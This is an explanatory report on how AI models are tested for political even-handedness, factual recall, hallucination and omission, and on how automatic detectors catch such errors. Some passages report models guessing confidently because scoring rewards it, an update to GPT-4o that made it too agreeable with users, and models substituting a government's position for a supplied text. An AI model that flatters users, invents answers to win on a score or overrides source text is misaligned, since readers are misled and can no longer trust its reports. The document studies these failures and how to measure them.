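More recent models vary widely in how they handle politically sensitive requests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving claims critical of China and with harmless political requests. The two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points for ten models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied 64 points less often when the claims were critical of China, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). These figures measure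 compliance, so they don't show whether the answers were accurate or complete.

### The laboratories' even-handedness tests

AI companies also run tests of political bias, but these mostly compare a model's treatment of one side with its treatment of the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. A model then grades the answers in three ways:

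- Even-handedness: are both answers similarly helpful, detailed and well supported?
- Opposing perspectives: does the answer acknowledge counterarguments or uncertainty?
- Refusals: does the model decline to help?

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, was also the grader. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

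The models being compared were also tested under different conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual background instructions, including one to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones.

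OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most questions aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. If 1% of answers were political, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Scores have since come close to the maximum. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site's own test found two of these models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are far too few to confirm 99%. Most of these tests focus on American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules in other languages and found that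 a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt.

None of these scores measures faithfulness, because the graders don't compare the answers with a source document. A model could get full marks for even-handedness by writing equally persuasive essays for and against the invented rent-subsidy pilot, even if it stated in both that the pilot cost £40 million, a figure that isn't in the committee report. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so the test doesn't cover how ChatGPT chooses or reads sources.

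A faithful summary can be unbalanced. A summary of one party's manifesto should be one-sided and attribute the claims to the party. If nine of ten submissions to an inquiry oppose a bill, a summary that gives each side equal space misrepresents them. A model trained to balance its answers might add a counterargument that is not in the source text, which would be a hallucination in a grounded task.

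An evaluator could adapt the paired method to test faithfulness. They could give a model two versions of the committee report, one with the ministry's and the auditor's figures swapped, and check whether each summary attributes 30 per cent and 10 per cent to the right party.

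## Why do these failures persist as models improve?

Language models guess partly because training and testing reward plausible answers more than admitting ignorance. The best-known version of this argument is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026. An earlier version appeared in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. Some models have since become much better at declining questions they can't answer. But they improved on questions with known answers, and questions about a disputed text often have none.

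### Why true training text still leads to false output

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of writing. Kalai and colleagues show that the model would produce falsehoods even if everything in that collection were true.

They compare writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test that mixes statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. It labels a statement "valid" if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements, and "error" otherwise. The theorem links the two tasks:

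share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements mislabelled) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Both corrections are usually small, because for most kinds of fact there are far more ways to be wrong than right, and pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. So a model that would mislabel 10% of the statements must get roughly 20% of its own output wrong.

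The proof looks at the two ways to mislabel a statement:

1. The model labels a false statement "valid". The test picks any particular false statement with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes this one with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as often.
2. The model labels a true statement "error". Suppose such statements make up a share *q* of the training text, and so *q*/2 of the test. A model that matches its training text must give about *q* of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest goes to false statements.

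A model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. It has no pattern to help it with a birthday it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text. Kalai and colleagues mention the details in town meeting notes as something else models are likely to get wrong, and much of local politics is recorded only in sources like these.

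The theorem applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Companies then train the model further, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models. They blame its persistence on how developers measure progress.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever *p* is above 0.

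A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose the tester wants an answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*. The right penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), because the expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 30% confident should expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better to decline. The expected scores for other cases are:

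| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that one gave very little. They propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question itself so that the model can adjust. They tried one on two small OpenAI models, using the short factual questions of SimpleQA:

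| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers earn credit | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told the same | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When scored only on accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's error rate rises from 21% to 77% when the instructions encourage guessing. How often a model hallucinates therefore depends on what the user appears to want, as well as on the model's knowledge.

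A second experiment tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question. Stating the penalty evidently wasn't enough to stop the models from guessing.

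These experiments show that whether a safeguard looks like an improvement can depend on the scoring rule, but not that leaderboards led companies to build models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, acknowledges that tests don't cause hallucinations directly. Any effect would have to come through the models and training methods that companies choose. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. However, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower than o4-mini on plain accuracy.

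### How far factual recall has improved

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors in roughly this way. Models answer short questions on 42 topics from memory. The test's net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. It drops questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

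The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, although only 12% of its responses were wrong.

The lowest hallucination rates have fallen sharply. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 4%. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest rates, at 88% (*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*). The next version cut that by 38 percentage points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

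Other companies' models haven't followed the same trend. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when it was uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

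Among the models with the most knowledge, the better news is in the share of all questions that they get wrong. The 2025 figures below come from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, and those for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last column follows from the accuracy and the hallucination rate, or for Fable 5.2 from its accuracy and its net score of 67:

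| Model | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

GPT-5 and Fable 5.1 have fairly similar hallucination rates, but Fable 5.1 gives half as many wrong answers because it knows so much more. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current test, at 8%. A user who wants few errors could choose a model that knows a great deal or one that readily declines, and can tell which kind a model is by looking at its hallucination rate and number of wrong answers together.

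### Longer conversations with sources

Results look much worse when models have to give detailed answers and cite sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

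Outside programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini checked up to five factual claims from each answer by looking up the cited source and reading its full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if the cited source was wrong, didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, one invented package or function made the whole answer a failure.

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% from memory and 30% with web search. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the rates were 54% and 38%. The questions about research papers show where search helps:

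| Model | Wrong or missing source | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models usually cited a real and relevant source, but they still often misreported its contents. Some of these errors happened because the models couldn't open PDFs and described papers they had not read. Half of the benchmark's research questions also came from obscure papers, with 5 to 30 citations each. The models are now about a year old. The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, close to the 93% agreement between the two annotators. However, that check covered only about 120 claims about research papers.

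Error rates rose as conversations went on, except in programming, where follow-up questions tended to become narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the context window. A researcher who questions an assistant about one inquiry for an afternoon could run into the same problem. Starting a fresh conversation would remove the old mistakes, although the study didn't test whether this helps.

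### Disputed texts have no complete answer key

A developer can train a model to decline questions about obscure birthdays because the birthdays are on record. The developer checks each answer against the record, rewarding correct answers and punishing wrong ones. Nobody has a record of whether the rent-subsidy pilot in the invented committee report cut evictions by 30 or 10 per cent.

The theory has the same gap. Kalai and colleagues assume that every possible statement is either valid or an error, and leave aside hard cases of definition. They build on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. If the training documents included both the ministry's claim and the auditor's, both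 would count as facts.

Penalties for wrong answers also work badly on the errors most typical of disputed texts. Suppose the committee report says that, according to the ministry, the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent, and a model writes, "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent." The model can assign a probability close to 1 to the figure being in the report, so it will answer even if the penalty is high. Its error is leaving out that the claim is the ministry's, and a rule about when to answer can't prevent that.

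When sources conflict, a reply that gives no definite answer can be correct. If a user asks "What was the true fall in evictions?", a model deserves full marks for replying that the sources disagree and the ministry has withheld the records, but a simple scoring rule might count that reply as a refusal. If the user asks for a summary of the report, however, a model that declines because the figures conflict is useless. Kalai and colleagues describe their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple, and they would like tests to cover hedged language too.

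A disputed document still provides part of an answer key. Anyone can check whether a summary attributes 30 per cent to the ministry and 10 per cent to the auditor, whatever the true figure is. A developer could therefore train a model to avoid swapped or lost attributions and invented quotations. But the document doesn't settle how much space Ms Oren's dissent deserves, or whether the summary should mention the ambiguity about 1 June. The developer must adopt a policy on these questions before rewarding one answer over another, and a different policy would train the model to write different summaries.

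Influential tests don't yet make full use of what can be checked. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience contributes 5% of the total. Two other tests in the index require models to work from long files. In one, GDP.pdf, an LLM judge checks the answer against a list of criteria without access to the source document. In the other, AA-Briefcase, the judge is given only the criteria and the finished work, and is instructed not to fail an item just because it can't check a cited source. An invented detail may therefore go unpenalized unless one of the criteria happens to cover it.

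Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, is stricter. It compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. Tests like this could give developers a reason to improve faithfulness, as penalties do for recall.

### When a model answers instead of declining

Models seem to decline more readily when they don't recognise a name. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves faint traces in the training data, which give the model some chance of guessing correctly.

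*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism that fits this pattern. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features that favour declining to answer by default, and others that respond to familiar names and switch the first set off. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and which sport he plays, the model declined to answer. When they artificially activated the second set of features, it replied that he plays chess. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

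Changing the model's internal activity changed its answer, which is experimental evidence of a cause. But the evidence comes from a small, old model and from questions about names. Supplying a document might have a similar effect, because it makes the subject familiar and so makes an answer seem available. Su and Cardie found that Wikipedia passages made models less likely to ask for clarification, which is consistent with this explanation, but the connection is conjecture.

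### Learned knowledge and long inputs

A model's learned knowledge can interfere with its use of a supplied document. Fan and colleagues point out that a model must set aside other things it knows to stay within a supplied text, so the task partly tests obedience. In the clearest example so far, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan and replaced it with the Chinese government's position. That could result from training on one sensitive topic, so it is weak evidence of a general tendency.

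Arbel and Hoffman's hidden contract clauses are better evidence that models have strong learned expectations, because the models could often predict a clause without seeing the contract. These expectations help models read typical documents but could mislead them when a document is unusual. They may explain why models nearly always chose the same wrong price for the extra bottles, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

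Documents can also override correct knowledge, as they did when a model changed its right answer about chewing gum in Singapore. So neither the training nor the text always determines a model's answer. A researcher could separate the two influences by replacing a figure in a familiar report with an unexpected one and checking which appears in the summary.

There is firmer evidence that models use long inputs unevenly. In experiments with shuffled sources, models favored whichever source came first, and speaking order affected their summaries of parliamentary debates. These experiments show that position matters, but not why. They also concern imbalance and omission more than invention. More capable models still have this problem, since GPT-5's summaries of political disputes were only slightly more balanced than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

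### Confident prose and agreement with the user

After pretraining, developers adjust models using ratings of their answers, some from people and some from LLM judges. If raters prefer confident answers, models will learn to sound confident. Scoring rules can also favor confident answers, even when the judge is unbiased. Under the instructions for WildBench, a widely used test, answers that don't help the user solve the problem get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while fair answers with errors such as hallucinations get 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. They also cite evidence that LLM judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

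Training experiments suggest the same. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Song and others warn that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains models with rewards, can make them less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. It is a reasonable guess that models drop "the ministry states that" because raters like direct sentences, but these experiments did not test it.

Ratings can also teach a model to agree with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too agreeable. The company said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the training that limited this tendency. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone else.

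The effect on factual disputes seems to vary. Chatbots in the NPR test rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed its own monastery, and three models kept giving the scientific consensus when users doubted it. But the newer models that did well on BBC news questions became much less accurate when a question contained a slightly wrong premise. Small errors in a question may be more dangerous than blatant ones because they don't prompt the model to check. For contested documents, a loaded request such as "Summarise how the pilot succeeded" could have a similar effect without stating anything false.

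### Does reasoning make summaries worse?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps greatly in mathematics. But several of them did badly on Vectara's harder summarisation test, which forbids any inference. A common explanation is that they add conclusions the source article doesn't state. This is only a conjecture, because comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

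Comparing a model with itself is more informative. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test of science summaries, step-by-step instructions slightly reduced broad conclusions in two GPT models and increased them in ChatGPT-4o. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two newer models on questions about legal cases:

| Model | Effort | Hallucinated claims | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
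| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Some reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.2, but extra effort made little difference to Opus. Both models wrote more detailed answers when they reasoned for longer. If a model makes more claims and the error rate per claim stays the same, the user gets more errors. This could happen in summaries too, but these models were answering legal questions.

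Reasoning also has no uniform effect on whether models decline to answer. Fan and colleagues cite results from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which reasoning made models less willing to decline. In their own tests with short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning, especially when asked about obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models declined less often.

### Will better models solve the problem?

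There is a good case that better models will solve much of the problem. In *HalluHard*, the average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5 Nano to 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues expect that more computation and better reading of sources will reduce unsupported claims in detailed answers. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. The low rates for Gemini 4 also show that a developer can make a model decline to answer far more often.

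Models already have some of the abilities needed to summarize fairly. In the Google test of conflicting search results, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually set out disagreements neutrally once the prompt stated what kind of conflict the sources contained. It struggled mainly to notice the conflict, which further training might improve. Developers can measure progress on attribution without deciding who was right, because the source text shows who said what.

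A model can improve overall and still get worse at reporting what matters. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor, but it lost 14 points on a test in Artificial Analysis' coding index because it omitted key facts more often. Successive versions of Qwen mostly refused fewer requests about sensitive images but gave the Chinese government's account more often. Developers therefore have to measure omission and slant separately if they want to reduce them, though neither result shows that such trade-offs are unavoidable.

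Better models will probably invent fewer quotations and misattribute fewer figures, because readers can check both against the documents. More capability can't settle how much space a dissent deserves or which of two reasonable readings to put first, since careful people who had read the whole file would still disagree. A better model could at least tell the reader that it had made such a choice.

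## Can automatic checks detect these errors?

Automatic checks catch many statements that a source contradicts or doesn't contain, but they miss most omissions. Their results also differ from each other and from human judgments so often that switching checkers can make a published error rate several times higher.

### How a detector works

A hallucination detector is a program that labels output sentences as supported or unsupported by a source. Most detectors work in four steps:

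1. Split the summary into claims. Some detectors use whole sentences, while others have a language model break each sentence into smaller facts.
2. Find the source passage most relevant to each claim. If the source is short, the detector may use all of it.
3. Test for entailment, meaning that the passage, if true, makes the claim true. A model trained on labelled pairs of texts estimates the probability of this, and the claim typically passes at 0.5 or above.
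4. Add up the labels. The detector reports the share of supported claims, or fails the whole summary if any claim fails.

Suppose a summary of the invented committee report has three sentences, each with one claim:

| Claim | Relevant passage in the report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry states that the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts. | The ministry's statement | Supported |
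| Most of the committee wants the pilot to continue. | The sentence on the committee's majority | Supported |
| The pilot cost £40 million. | None | Unsupported |

The summary scores 67%. If an editor deletes the sentence about the cost, the score rises to 100%, although the summary still omits the auditor's figure and Ms Oren's dissent.

The first step, splitting the text into claims, can itself introduce errors, for instance by cutting "the ministry states that" from a claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps.

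### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge can do all four steps at once, given a prompt with the source, the summary and a definition of hallucination. Atasoy and colleagues asked their judges for a short explanation, followed by the exact words that the article didn't support, or "none". A program then counted every answer except "none" as a hallucination.

A judge reads the whole summary, so it can in principle notice how the sentences fit together. An editor can also check its explanation. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that some commercial detectors return only a score, while others highlight suspicious words without showing the relevant source passage.

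Even a sentence-by-sentence check that never made a mistake would miss some types of error:

| Error type | Could a perfect check of each sentence catch it? |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Yes |
| Contradiction | Yes |
| Attribution loss | Yes, if it doesn't accept "the ministry states X" as proof of X |
| Overgeneralisation | Yes, if it compares the scope of the claim with the scope of the source |
| Omission | No, because there is no sentence to check |
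| False consensus | Only if the summary asserts agreement, as in "every member wants the pilot to continue" |
| Silent choice of reading | Only if the checker notices the other reading |

### Accuracy on hard cases

Researchers often measure checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the checker flags and the share of good summaries that it passes. A checker that guessed at random would score 50%.

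*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries by ten models, based on articles whose summaries five detectors often disagreed about. No detector tested scored above 58%. The selection partly explains the low scores, because when two detectors disagree about a summary, one must be wrong. But even the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored this low, and it was not used in the selection.

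*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* left out FaithBench's borderline cases and tested more judges. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored 80–85% on three other datasets but 63% on FaithBench. HHEM-2.1-Open, the detector then behind Vectara's leaderboard, scored 64–77% on the others and 53% on FaithBench when it judged whole summaries. Both were used to help select the FaithBench articles, which puts them at a disadvantage on that dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini was not used in the selection, and its best score on FaithBench was 69%.

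FaithJudge raised o3-mini's score to 84% by showing it nine other summaries of the same article with the errors marked. It flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. This method suits a leaderboard, where people can annotate summaries of each article once and reuse the annotations, but a newly published inquiry report would not have any annotated summaries to use.

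Tests with planted errors make detectors look much better than they are. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored an almost perfect F1 of 0.996 on a dataset of deliberately wrong answers, but about 0.67 on two datasets of natural errors.

One of those two was their own dataset, TRIVIA+, on which a plain LLM judge did slightly better than any other method. It caught 82% of hallucinated answers, but 40% of its flags were false alarms. For sources longer than 5,000 characters (roughly two pages), its F1 fell from about 0.72 to 0.62, and the other methods' scores fell to 0.50–0.59. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.52 if hallucinations were as common among the long sources as in the whole dataset (35%). The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so current judges may do better.

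False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. The judge's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of good answers. If 5 of 100 summaries contained a hallucination, a judge with the same rates would flag about 4 of those 5 and 28 of the other 95. Only about one flag in eight would be right, so an editor would soon stop reading the flags.

### Finding what is missing

Asking an LLM judge whether a summary leaves anything out doesn't work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They took carefully checked notes and made copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the notes against the transcripts.

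The judges ranked the copy below the original in 79–94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Ties counted as half, and guessing would score 50%. Without the original for comparison, two of the judges flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones. A judge that the researchers use in their own business ranked only 52% of the pairs with omissions correctly.

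Changing the wording of the prompt or taking several votes didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note helped. A program that did this flagged 25% of notes with an omission and 3% of complete ones, while a single prompt with the same instructions flagged 37% and 6%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact again elsewhere. The original eight judges also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have hurt their performance.

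For the committee report, the list would include the auditor's figure and Ms Oren's dissent, and checking the summary against it would show that both are missing. Speaker-level scoring of parliamentary summaries works the same way, with a list of speakers instead of facts.

The hard part is deciding which facts belong on the list. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two other models, given a written rubric, reached a kappa of 0.66. Doctors can write such a rubric because they broadly agree on what endangers a patient, but the ministry and the auditor would probably write different ones.

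Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for omissions by changing the source. Suppose someone edits the committee report so that the auditor puts the fall at 12 per cent instead of 10. A summary that reports the 10 per cent should now seem much less likely to a language model, while one that never mentions the auditor should seem about as likely as before. The method measures the change as

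Δ = *ℓ*(summary given the original source) − *ℓ*(summary given the altered source)

where *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method separated complete summaries from incomplete ones with an AUC of 0.76–0.83, depending on the model. The best of the ordinary methods, an entailment test, reached 0.64. But Δ also changes when the source is only reworded, and correcting for this lowered the AUC to 0.59–0.62. Someone also has to choose which fact to test.

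### True sentences that mislead together

A summary can mislead by putting true sentences in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked it.

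In one test, a model rewrote summaries of 1,303 stories and television episodes, keeping every event but changing the order. FactScore, which checks small facts one at a time, had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. GPT-4o mini, which read the whole text, did best, with 0.64. These are small or old models, but a stronger one would still miss changes in order if it checked each fact in isolation. Zheng and colleagues improved on such methods by also checking the order of events.

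The same thing can happen in a political summary. "The auditor put the fall at 10 per cent. The ministry withheld the eviction records" suggests that the ministry was reacting to the audit. The committee report supports both sentences but doesn't connect them.

### People disagree about the labels

Researchers score checkers against human labels, but people often disagree about what a source supports. Most of FaithBench's annotators specialized in hallucination detection, but Bao and colleagues report that in some batches, agreement before discussion was no better than chance. For borderline cases, they added the labels "benign", for additions that a reader would accept, and "questionable", for cases where people might differ. In Chen and colleagues' project, a single trained annotator was correct about 77% of the time, close to the LLM judge's 75%.

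Annotators can also differ widely in how readily they see a conflict between a summary and its source. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), software matched sentences from summaries of disaster reports with source sentences that might support them, and three annotators judged 60 of these pairs. The first annotator found 11 pairs in which the source refuted the summary, the second found 4 and the third found none. On reports about cyber attacks, three general analysts found 16, 3 and 0 refutations, and three security experts found 1, 2 and 14.

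Many of these refutations did not indicate errors in the summary. The software sometimes picked a source sentence about an earlier or later stage of the event, when the facts were different. The annotators may have disagreed about whether an out-of-date passage refutes a sentence, which is a question of conflict policy. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries in 2023, but newer models wouldn't remove this disagreement because it is between people.

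People are more likely to agree with a model's verdict if they see it before giving their own. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. GPT-4o and the judges gave the same grade in 56% of cases when the judges worked alone, and in 72% when the judges saw GPT-4o's grade first. Seeing that grade may have helped the judges avoid mistakes, or it may have swayed them.

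There is some evidence that models are right more often than the original labels suggest. An independent person who re-judged 537 of the pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the first human judge (kappa 0.07), though agreement was low in both cases. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, two models sometimes agreed with each other but not with the dataset's label. The adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 such cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. But the adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they had read the models' explanations.

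### Changing the definition changes the rate

The hallucination rate an automatic check reports can depend heavily on how the check defines hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) used an LLM judge to check AI-written notes of 100 medical consultations. The rate was 35.2% when the judge was instructed to flag anything the transcript didn't explicitly state. It was 9.1% when the judge was instructed to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, with help from a medical database. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

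Some of the literal judge's flags were plainly wrong. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Whether other flags were right depends on what the reader wants from a note. For example, it flagged "peptic ulcer disease" because the doctor never said the term, but the symptoms the patient described and the tests the doctor ordered pointed to it.

The automatic check and the human annotators found nearly the same average error rate, but this is limited evidence that the check is accurate, because they could have flagged different claims. Augnito's team also develops tools for clinical notes, so it has an interest in finding a lower error rate.

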